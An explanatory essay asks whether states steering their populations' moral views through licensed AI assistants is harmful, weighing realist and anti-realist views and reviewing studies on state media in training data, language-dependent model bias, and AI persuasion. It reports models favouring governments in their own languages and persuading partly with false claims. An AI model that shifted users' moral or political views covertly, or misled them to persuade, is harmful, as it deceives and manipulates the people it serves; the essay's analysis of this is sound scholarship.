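# Is it harmful if states use AI to steer their populations toward different moral views? How realists and anti-realists can judge

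## What is being judged, and the terms needed to judge it

People ask moral questions of AI assistants, which are programs built on language models. A state that decides which assistants its population can use therefore has some influence over the moral advice people get. *Steering* means deliberately using that influence to shape the population's moral views, by requiring, favouring or blocking particular AI models. If several states steer towards different values, their populations' moral views may diverge. Whether that would be harmful depends partly on what morality is, and philosophers disagree about that.

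The process might start with a government licensing some models, banning others or paying to train its own, taking into account the values the models promote. People would consult those models about their parents, their diet and their votes. Some would change their minds, perhaps gradually, and children would grow up with the new views. If people in another country did the same with different models, the gap between the two populations would widen. Any of these steps could fail. A population might ignore its assistants, or distrust them because the government picked them. How far this process is already under way is an empirical question, separate from whether it would be bad.

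A population's *moral trajectory* is the path its moral views take over decades or longer. A *bloc* is a state, or a group of states, that steers its population toward one set of values. *Moral convergence* happens when different people or societies come to hold the same moral views, whether or not those views are true.

### Countries A and B

Suppose countries A and B start out with the same spread of moral opinion, and each government then licenses only AI assistants with the values it prefers. The two countries' assistants differ on how much obedience and care adults owe their parents, and on whether animal suffering counts morally.

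A woman has a job offer in another city, but her father is in failing health and wants her to stay. In A, the assistant tells her that she owes him care and a good deal of deference, and should turn the job down. In B, the assistant advises her to weigh his needs alongside her own plans and not to treat his wishes as binding. Later she asks whether to pay more for eggs from uncaged hens. The assistant in A tells her that the hens' pain gives her no moral reason either way, while the one in B tells her that it gives her a strong reason to pay more. Both assistants give her the same facts about what hens feel, and differ only in the moral weight they attach to those facts.

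Suppose two moral views each start with the support of half the adults in each country: that a grown child should obey a parent about where to live, and that an animal's suffering matters in itself. Twenty years later, support for obedience is 75% in A and 25% in B, and support for the view about animals is 20% in A and 80% in B. These numbers are made up to specify how large a change is being judged.

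The dispute about parents seems to be a difference that both countries could accept. A decent society could plausibly balance loyalty and gratitude against independence in more than one way. Parents and grown children also both take part in the argument. A daughter in A who resents the rule can say so, and she may one day be the ageing parent herself. But if the people of A keep their cages, the harm falls on the hens, who can't take part in either country's debate.

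Some of the gap over parents might not be a difference in values. If A has no public pensions and B has generous ones, people in both could agree that nobody should be poor in old age and still expect different things of a daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a similar example, in which someone judges polygamy right in one society and wrong in another only because its consequences differ. Both judgments could then be true without qualification. Wong's *Descriptive relativism* (1998) gives the relativist's reply that such explanations fit some disagreements but not others, and lists the rightness of eating animals as one they don't fit. The gap over hens is therefore more likely to be a difference in values, at least once both populations have the same facts.

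### What realists and anti-realists claim

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist who accepts the sentence "Caging hens is wrong" thinks it reports a fact, which would still be a fact if everybody in A and B came to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of independence with a diamond. The diamond is carbon whatever we think, but its being worth $1,000 seems to depend on what we think. Realists think moral facts are like the fact that the diamond is carbon.

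"Realism" is also used more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as a realist anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further commitment that only some accounts add. The stricter sense, which includes that commitment, suits the question of steering better, because a fact that changed with public opinion could hardly show that a government had moved opinion the wrong way. But strict realism doesn't imply that anyone knows the moral facts. If those facts don't depend on our thinking, A and B could both be wrong about them.

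*Moral anti-realism* is the family of views that deny such attitude-independent moral truths. Its members have little else in common.

*Relativism* is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a community's or a person's standards. "Caging hens is wrong" may then be true relative to B's standards and false relative to A's, with no further question of whether it is simply true. A relativist need not be an anti-realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism describes a hypothetical person who thinks that different duties bind different castes and that the universe just is that way. This person is both a relativist and a realist. The relativism that matters for A and B is the more familiar kind, which ties moral truth to standards that a population holds and a state could change.

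*Subjectivism* ties moral truth to a person's attitudes. In the simplest version, "Caging hens is wrong" means "I disapprove of caging hens". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* recounts the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson's objection that this makes real disagreement impossible. A citizen of B who condemns cages and a citizen of A who defends them would each be describing their own feelings, and both would be right. *Idealised subjectivism* ties moral truth instead to the attitudes a person would have after reflecting well. The sentence about hens is then true for a citizen of A if she would oppose cages after learning the facts and thinking them through, and she can be wrong about whether she would.

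*Expressivism* is the view that moral claims express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts. Simple subjectivism treats calling something wrong as saying that you dislike it, whereas expressivism treats it as more like booing, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. In the English philosopher A. J. Ayer's early version, "Caging hens is wrong" amounts to something like saying "Caging hens!" in a disapproving tone. In Allan Gibbard's later version, the claim is closer to a plan, and the speaker rules out caging hens much as one rules out an option when forming an intention.

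Expressivists have a well-known difficulty explaining what "Caging hens is wrong" means when it is part of a longer sentence. Someone can say "If caging hens is wrong, then paying someone to cage them is wrong" without disapproving of anything. Many expressivists also want to keep ordinary talk of moral truth. They can do so if "It is true that caging hens is wrong" adds nothing to "Caging hens is wrong". An expressivist in B can then sincerely call the prevailing view in A false.

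*Constructivism* is the view that moral truths are what follows from a practical standpoint, such as that of a person who values things. From that person's standpoint, "caging hens is wrong" is true if it follows from what they already value, together with the facts. Schwartz and Velasco take their version of this definition from the philosopher Sharon Street.

Constructivists disagree about whether all such standpoints lead to the same moral principles. Christine Korsgaard, building on Kant, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in herself and in everyone else, so all reasoners share some moral principles. Street denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes her example of an ideally coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering and makes no error of reasoning in doing so. Some constructivists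 reject the anti-realist label, and Korsgaard calls her position "procedural realism". For A and B, the disagreement over shared principles matters more than the label. If Korsgaard is right, one set of principles applies in both countries, though it is unclear whether an argument from the value of rational capacities covers hens. If Street is right, there may be as many correct answers as there are starting points.

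*Error theory* is the view that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but none are true because there are no moral facts. It is usually compared to an atheist's view of "God loves you". An error theorist thinks "Caging hens is wrong" and "Caring for your father is a duty" are both untrue, though she may still hate the caging of hens.

So anti-realists don't have to regard A and B as equally correct. For example, an idealised subjectivist could think that nearly everyone in A is wrong about hens, if those people would reject cages on reflection.

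### Pluralism and tolerance are different matters

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values which cannot all be fully realised together. It is a claim about what is valuable, not about what makes value claims true, though people often mistake it for a kind of relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) treats it as independent of any particular metaethical view. A realist can hold that devotion to parents and a life of one's own are both real goods, and that A and B have each found an acceptable balance. Pluralists can also explain why the woman with the job offer may reasonably regret what she gave up even if she chose well, since it was a different kind of good from the one she gained and not just a smaller amount of the same good.

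Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, holds that pluralists, unlike relativists, recognise rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. One possible implication he mentions is that a society may contain radically different but equally permissible moralities. That would cover the two countries' rules about parents. It less clearly covers A's view of hens, because giving their pain no weight is not a way of balancing it against other values. To defend A, a pluralist would have to argue that animal suffering does not belong on the list of moral values at all.

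Tolerance here is a policy of not interfering with conduct that one thinks wrong. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) calls a strong version "normative relativism", on which it is wrong even to pass judgment on people who have adopted a different morality. Relativism about moral truth does not imply normative relativism. If moral truth varies between societies, "People ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them.

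Wong once proposed an extra premise to link relativism to tolerance, which the relativism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The premise is that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, B may be unable to offer anything that counts as a reason by A's standards, and so B should hold back. But the argument depends mostly on this premise, which is of use only to people who accept it. Realists can be tolerant too, because thinking that A is plainly wrong about hens does not commit them to thinking that B may interfere.

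### Four things "harmful" may mean

People who argue about A and B can easily talk past one another, because "harmful" may mean at least four things. (The division is a working one and not a standard taxonomy.)

It may mean that people come to hold false moral beliefs. If animal suffering does count, the share of adults in A who deny a moral truth, or at least fail to accept it, has risen from 50% to 80% over twenty years. This sense comes most naturally to realists. An error theorist thinks people who called anything wrong were already mistaken before any government got involved.

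Harm may mean that people or animals fare worse. For example, more hens may live in cages, a father in B may spend his last years alone, or a daughter in A may give up work she would have loved. This can happen even when no one holds a false moral view, since people in B might hold the true view about hens and still buy the cheap eggs.

People might also lose the chance to correct their mistakes. The extreme case is *lock-in*, in which a set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Suppose A bans foreign assistants, puts the approved one in every school, and trains each new model to agree with the last. A mistake about hens could then persist after everyone who made it had died. Divergence and lock-in can each occur without the other. A and B might differ sharply while people in both go on arguing and changing their minds, and a world that agreed on everything could still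 be locked in.

Lastly, a state may wrong people by how it changes their views, whatever those views are. If B is right about animals but its assistants persuade people by concealing every opposing argument, B's citizens end up with a true belief and the hens do better, yet the citizens still seem to have a complaint. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian constructivist, could explain why. She argues that no group of agents can coherently adopt principles that undermine the agency of some of its members, and she derives from this a prohibition on coercion and deceit.

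All four senses need a comparison. Divergence may look bad compared with a world where both countries reach the truth, but rather good compared with one where both get A's assistants. It also matters whether the objection is to the steering, to the gap between the countries' values, or to the values themselves. Concealing arguments would be just as objectionable if A and B had steered their populations toward identical values, so that objection is to the steering. An objection to the cages in A is to A's values, and it would be stronger if B came to share them.

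Judging the case requires answering several questions, roughly in this order. Are states steering their populations apart, or do the differences have other causes? If there are moral truths, does divergence keep people from them, or do separated groups find better answers sooner? If there are none, what reasons do people have, by their own standards, to accept the divergence or object to it? Does having several blocs protect against one mistaken set of values ruling everywhere? And what should someone conclude if they are unsure which view of morality is true?

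## Checking whether populations are being steered apart

States can use AI models to move two populations' moral views apart only if the models' values differ by state, talking to a model changes people's moral views, and the changes last. Models' answers about governments and their records vary with who built the model and the language of the question. But Chinese, American and European models are fairly similar on many social and moral questions. Conversations with models change people's opinions, but experiments have mostly measured political opinions, and over weeks rather than years. States have changed people's political values for decades by older means. No study yet seems to show all three conditions being met in one population.

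### Do models differ along state lines?

A government can influence a model it doesn't regulate, because models learn from text on the web and governments publish a lot of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China.

CulturaX is a public collection of web text that developers can use to train models. Researchers searched its Chinese documents for long runs of words that also appeared in newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or in articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 1.64% of the documents matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site,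 so most of the text had spread elsewhere before anyone collected it.

To see how such text affects a model, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, which anyone can download and modify. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Training on ordinary Chinese web text shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly.

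They also tested commercial models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. Finally, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended to favour a government more in its own country's language than in English if the country had little press freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

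The result across countries is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on. Waight and colleagues grant that each study has other possible explanations, and base their case on all six together. That case seems strong, but it doesn't establish the kind of steering that happens in countries A and B. The commercial models were all American, so the differences were between languages, not between countries' models. The questions were about leaders and institutions, not parents or hens. The researchers also think the influence has so far been unintentional, whereas steering is deliberate. They worry that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose.

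Governments that wanted to steer their populations with AI would have a head start in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, which the evaluation company Vals AI published that October. Ozerov counted an answer as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, described the government positively or favoured government authority on a question of what ought to be done. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer and often endorsed the official position instead. But some criticised the government plainly. When asked whether China violates human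 rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed who had documented the violations.

Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. The same model can therefore give different answers to different populations, and a state could steer people without having its own model.

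Laws can also affect what foreign models will do. The Gold Report, a newsletter, describes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. The study's leader gave as one reason a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where people can be jailed for criticising the head of state. The model's responses differed by state, but again on a political matter.

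### On social questions the models cluster

In June 2026 *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used to compare values in more than a hundred countries. The survey's results can be plotted on two axes, one running from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance and self-expression, and the other from traditional and religious values to secular ones. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all the models fell in the self-expression half except Talkie, which was trained only on texts published before 1931. An American model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were both further towards self-expression than Sweden. None of the models was close to the countries of Latin America or Africa.

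The differences that remained didn't follow borders very well. The investor Tunguz notes that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 are very close together on *The Economist*'s chart, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model are at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* reports that Chinese models avoid or limit answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, yet many give answers close to progressive ones on civil rights, same-sex marriage and gun control. Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* describes an earlier comparison of models from February 2025, in which the French Mistral, the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek all particularly emphasized following rules, while other models emphasized independent thought and action more.

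Models may be similar because they learn from much the same text, and they can stay similar even when a developer tries to make one different. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a *Washington Post* test that included Arya, a model that the social media company Gab says it built on Christian values and conservative principles. Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The test was about politics, but it suggests that a government that simply orders a model with certain values may not get one.

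However, the comparison in *The Economist* probably understates how far models can differ. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* notes that the models answered in English. Ozerov found that Chinese models' answers about China change a good deal between English and Chinese, and their answers about religion or family might too. To find out, someone would have to give the models the survey in each population's own language.

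### What China and the United States demand

China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to adhere to the "core values of socialism", as The Decoder reported. The twelve official values include harmony, equality, patriotism and friendship, so they leave a lot of room for interpretation. A draft standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists content that violates these values as a safety risk.

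China has added two sets of requirements since its 2023 rules. The first, a national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. In the note to its translation, CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. The second covers services that imitate human personalities. It may matter more for the woman deciding about her father, since people are likely to confide in these services. Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations on Human-Like AI* says the draft required all content from these services to conform to the core socialist values. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

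The main American rule covers only what the federal government buys. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies may ask a seller what it changed to comply with another government's regulations. *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the principles to the Department of Energy's own contracts. Vought's memorandum expressly excludes regulation of models used outside the government, but a company that sells one model to both the government and the public may well give both the same answers.

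The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would reach the public directly. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the commission would act against companies that distort a model's outputs towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. The FTC presents Colorado's AI law as an example of a state making companies alter outputs to suit its ideology. It took comments on the proposal until 31 July 2026.

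Although the American approach calls for neutrality, which supporters can call the opposite of steering, officials still have to decide which judgments count as ideological, and the order behind the memorandum is called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Neither country's rules determine what a model should tell someone about hens.

### A gap between models is not a gap between peoples

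It is easy to see two countries' models disagree and conclude that the two populations are moving apart. *The Economist*'s comparison shows why this is a mistake. The models had values unlike those of most countries in the survey, including countries where people use them every day. If values passed easily from models to users, Mexicans and Nigerians who use today's models would be moving towards roughly the same place as everyone else, and the likely result would be convergence. (The models' likeness also means that they may share moral errors, which matters for whether having several blocs offers any insurance.)

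The opposite mistake is also possible. Two populations might drift apart while using the same model, because it answers differently in their two languages or because they ask it different things. One has to ask the people of A and B about their moral views to find out whether they are diverging.

### Does talking to a model change moral views?

In persuasion experiments, people usually give their opinion on a scale, talk to a model that argues for one side, and then give their opinion again. A comparison group talks to a model about something else.

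Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, did this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Mediafax cites such research for the claim that a conversation can be up to four times as persuasive as an election advertisement. The election experiments measured preferences between candidates, but the same researchers also found large effects on support in Massachusetts for legalising psychedelic drugs, which is at least partly a moral question.

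*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than tailoring its arguments to the individual. When the researchers followed up with some participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, so people weren't just agreeing with the machine out of politeness.

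In both of these studies the researchers told the model to persuade people. The assistants in A and B only lean one way when someone asks for advice, and fewer experiments test that. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had Americans discuss unfamiliar political topics and divide up a city budget with a model that leaned left, right or neither way. People moved towards the model's side, even when it was opposed to their own party's. The researchers measured the shift straight afterwards, so it is unclear how long it lasted.

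Fewer experiments test moral judgments directly, and they are older. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, had Americans read advice from ChatGPT before judging whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. Participants tended to follow it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. This is some evidence that models can change moral judgments, but few people have a settled view on such dilemmas, and their views on what they owe a parent may be much harder to change.

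A shift of 4 or 10 points, much of which may fade within a month, is far from what happens in A and B, where a net 25% of adults change sides over twenty years. The comparison is imperfect, though. Points on a scale measure how strongly people hold a view, so a small average shift might change hardly anyone's position on a yes-or-no question. But the people in these experiments had only one or two conversations with a model and then went back to hearing everybody else, while the people of A would consult the approved assistant for two decades and might not be able to consult any other. We can't tell from a month-long experiment whether small effects would add up over that time, level off, or make people suspicious.

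Both large studies found that the models persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and that some of their claims were false. If an assistant in A turned people against cage reform by telling them that hens hardly feel pain, it would have changed a factual belief but perhaps not their values.

### Does steering last?

No country has used AI models for long enough to show whether steering through them lasts, so the best evidence comes from older methods. Germany was one country until after the Second World War, then lived under two systems until 1990. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) uses a large household survey to compare what people from East and West Germany thought the state should do for groups such as the old, the sick and the unemployed. The answers came from 1997 and 2002, years after reunification.

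East Germans still wanted the state to do more. The gap remained when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for differences in income and other economic circumstances, and it was larger among older people, who had spent longer under communism. It was also shrinking, and they estimated that it would close in one to two generations, or roughly 20 to 40 years.

However, communism also brought guaranteed jobs and state nurseries, so the study can't separate the effects of propaganda from the effects of getting used to that way of life. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, also point out that the two regions differed before the division, for instance in the size of their working class, and that many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before the steering, or be due to who stayed.

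Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, better isolated the effect of the teaching. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks, and provinces started using them in different years. Students of nearly the same age therefore studied different books depending on where they lived. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old, allowing for differences between provinces and between year groups. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government, had different views of democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The government had said it wanted these changes. The evidence that the students also behaved differently was mixed.

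This study is probably the closest test of A's policy, because a state changed the content of something people learn from and their views moved in the direction it intended. But the study again measured political attitudes, and only in students at one elite university who had been in high school a few years earlier. The German study suggests that such attitudes can last for decades after a state stops promoting them, but also that they fade once people live with other influences. So the effects of steering can last a long time without amounting to lock-in, at least if the state eventually stops.

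### Would values diverge anyway?

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed World Values Survey answers that more than 400,000 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022. Countries' values grew further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Neighbouring countries became more alike, so something like regional blocs was forming. Almost all of this happened before AI chatbots were publicly available.

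*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* describes growing disagreement around the world on questions such as the morality of suicide and the importance of teaching children perseverance. The essay suggests that wealth gives people more choice, and that they use it to live by values their culture already had. It supports this with a comparison within China. Rice-growing areas were barely more collectivist than other areas in 1990, on a measure that includes divorce and living alone, but clearly more so by 2020. Both were under the same national government throughout, so it is hard to attribute the widening gap to states steering their populations apart.

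If A and B drift apart after they license different assistants, the drift alone doesn't show that the assistants caused it. Researchers would need to compare it with what would have happened without the assistants. That would be easier to estimate if A introduced its assistants one province at a time, because researchers could then compare provinces, as Cantoni and colleagues did.

### Telling a difference in values from a difference in facts

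Even a real and growing gap in moral opinion might come from different factual beliefs or circumstances, such as A's lack of public pensions. Researchers can check this by describing a case in which the facts and circumstances are the same for everyone and seeing whether the disagreement remains.

Il Post quotes a World Values Survey item stating that men have more right to a job than women when work is short. Suppose 60% of people in A agree and 20% in B. People in A might agree because most families there live on a man's wage and there is no unemployment benefit, so children go hungry when a man loses his job. Or they might think a woman's career matters less than a man's. An interviewer could ask both populations who should get a job: a mother who is her family's only earner, or an equally qualified man with nobody to support. If most people in A would give it to the mother, as in B, the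 original gap came largely from circumstances. If they would still give it to the man, the gap is more likely to be a difference in values. Answers to the original item, whether from a person or a model, can't show which explanation is right.

The method is limited because people don't always accept the facts they are asked to suppose. Someone who thinks mothers shouldn't be earners may have trouble imagining the case at all. The American philosopher Richard Brandt met a related problem in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), his study of a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi adults let children play so roughly with captured birds that the birds often died. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds don't feel pain, but couldn't find one. He took this as evidence, though not proof, of a basic difference in values. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later replied that outsiders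 can rarely be confident that they understand what such a practice means to the people who take part in it.

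## Judging by a realist standard: does divergence keep people from moral truth?

Suppose people in A and B know the same facts about hens, live in similar circumstances, and still disagree about whether the hens' pain matters. A moral realist thinks there is a true answer, and the two governments can't both be steering people towards it. This is some reason to object to steering populations apart, but a weaker one than it may seem, because people could also miss the truth if no state steered them, or if everyone in the world agreed.

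### The argument from error

Written out in steps, the worry goes like this. (The wording is a reconstruction, since realists have mostly written about disagreements that nobody planned.)

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.
2. Two incompatible moral claims cannot both be true.
3. A and B are steering their populations towards incompatible moral claims.
4. So at least one of them is steering its population towards a false moral claim.
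5. Coming to believe a false moral claim is a harm.
6. So steering the two populations apart harms at least one of them.

Realists will accept the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that realists treat moral disagreements as conflicts of belief. If Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, they can't both be right, just as they couldn't both be right if they disagreed about whether the Earth is older than four thousand years. Both countries could still be wrong, since the truth about hens might lie somewhere between the two assistants' answers.

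The third premise is less secure, because views can sound incompatible when they aren't. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, considers two communities that use the word "wrong" for such different actions that they may not mean the same thing by it. After twenty years with different assistants, people in A and B might likewise mean different things by "duty". But Enoch points out that a realist can accept that the meanings differ and still insist that there is a fact about the actions themselves.

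Even if every premise is true, the argument leaves out the people who are steered towards the truth. Suppose an animal's suffering does matter in itself. Half the adults in each country believed this at the start, and twenty years later 20% in A and 80% in B do. If the countries are the same size, the steering has led as many people to the truth as away from it, and half of all the adults are still right. Half would also still be right if the claim were false. Whenever two states steer people towards views that flatly contradict each other, and one of those views is false, the other is true.

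The exact balance comes from the made-up numbers, but the argument gives no reason to expect more error overall. To reach that conclusion, a realist also has to argue that people would have got closer to the truth if their governments hadn't steered them.

### Would people agree if nobody steered them?

Realism doesn't imply that anyone knows the moral truths, so it doesn't imply that people will come to agree on them. Enoch defends a strong version, on which moral truths are objective and can't be reduced to facts about nature or psychology. He argues that disagreement has little force against it, since some of the people who disagree could be wrong. For example, people often cite the ancient Greeks who defended slavery, but their view shows only that there is no truth about slavery that everyone has always accepted.

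A better argument against realism is that moral disagreement is easier to explain if moral beliefs just reflect people's ways of life. If they reflect objective facts, it seems odd that so many people miss those facts. Enoch replies that realists have many explanations, such as that moral questions are hard, people reason badly, and they tend to believe what suits them. For example, the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it is easy to see why hardly anyone agrees, because agreeing would mean either giving up most of what we own or thinking of ourselves as terrible people. Enoch also notes that people's views on disputed moral questions closely follow their interests. It would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North saw nothing wrong with it.

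Enoch's explanations of moral disagreement include manipulation by people with interests of their own, which would cover steering. If A and B disagree about hens because their governments chose assistants that disagree, their disagreement is little evidence against moral truth, since the steering would have produced it whether or not there was a truth. But this explanation is also a problem for realists, because the easier it is to manipulate people's moral beliefs, the less reason anyone has to trust their own. Enoch admits that moral facts would be little comfort if nobody could discover them.

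Disagreement is more of a problem for realists if it would persist among people who knew the facts and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible example from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that white people in the American South were more accepting of violent responses to insults than those in the North. They traced this to herding societies in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violence helped deter cattle theft. No obvious factual mistake explains the difference, though it might still disappear if both groups reflected more systematically. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, uses the term "convergentist" for realists who grant that some kind of disagreement would count against their view but deny that anyone has found it. Disagreement between A and B can't settle that dispute, because people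 who hear only the assistant their government picked are far from the ideal conditions for moral reasoning.

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, thinks, roughly, that what is right is what everyone would want done if they were fully informed and their desires fitted together coherently. On his view, if people's desires wouldn't converge even then, there would be no moral facts. Smith thought we should be quite optimistic about reaching agreement under better conditions, but Enoch doubts that the desires of all rational creatures would converge. Smith's view makes moral truth depend on what people would want, so it is realism only in the broader sense.

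If Smith is right, the important question is whether the people of A and B would want the same thing for hens if they had all the facts and thought clearly. We can't tell from their present disagreement, and governments that limit which arguments people hear make it harder to find out.

### Is agreement a sign of truth?

Agreement might be evidence for a moral claim even if it isn't part of what makes the claim true. Huemer (2016) defends realism this way in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He sees a single trend towards what he calls liberalism, which is treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are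 now.

Huemer argues that anti-realists can't explain this trend. American attitudes to segregation changed within decades, which is too fast for evolution, and the change didn't happen because racists had fewer children. If each moral change had a separate cultural explanation, it would be a coincidence that they all went in the same direction. Realists can say that people gradually discovered the truth, as they did in science, where societies began with very different beliefs about how the Earth formed or what causes disease and slowly came to agree.

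Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains moral convergence without appealing to moral truths. Most people dislike being abused by those above them, and they have often demanded better treatment when they had enough power to do so. He thinks hunter-gatherers did this a couple of hundred thousand years ago, when they overthrew the dominant males who ruled them. People also find it easier to empathise with others as societies become safer and richer. According to Cofnas, neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth. He thinks realists and anti-realists can both expect convergence, so convergence by itself supports neither side, and he doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

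Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that there isn't much of a coincidence to explain, because societies influenced each other by copying examples, negotiating and using force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance, came out of talks at the United Nations after a war that had affected many countries at once. Hopster also draws on historical work on abolition, according to which people had questioned the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement took off, and the movement's success depended on wage labour becoming a workable alternative. He concludes that anti-realists explain the history better. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, denies that realists can account for moral progress.

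Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument as a defence of Enoch's kind of realism. But Arvan thinks Cofnas's history supports a different kind, in which moral truths are about what enlightened self-interest requires. On this view, if slaves and eventually their masters are better off without slavery, then people who pursue their long-term interests and end up rejecting slavery have found a moral truth. Critics say this is a theory of prudence, not morality. It also makes moral truth depend on people's aims, so it isn't strict realism.

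Arvan's view handles obedience to parents better than it handles the treatment of hens. If A's rules about obedience are bad for daughters, they can argue, vote or move abroad until keeping the rules is no longer worthwhile. Hens can't do any of this. Arvan counts aims that come from sympathy as part of self-interest, so people who care about hens have a reason to free them. But it is unclear what reason he could give someone in A who grew up not caring about hens.

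Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, notes that many of the groups that won better treatment did so partly by campaigning for themselves, which chickens can't do. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and has grown enormously since. Even if Huemer is right about slavery and democracy, the trend he describes may not extend to chickens. It also isn't reliable in the short run, since countries have grown further apart in recent decades on tolerance and self-expression, which are close to Huemer's liberal values.

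Cofnas and Hopster's case that history doesn't support strict realism seems stronger than the opposing case. But someone who already accepts realism can still ask how much evidence agreement between societies provides for a particular moral claim. Hopster's point about influence matters most here, because societies that copied each other didn't each work out the answer independently.

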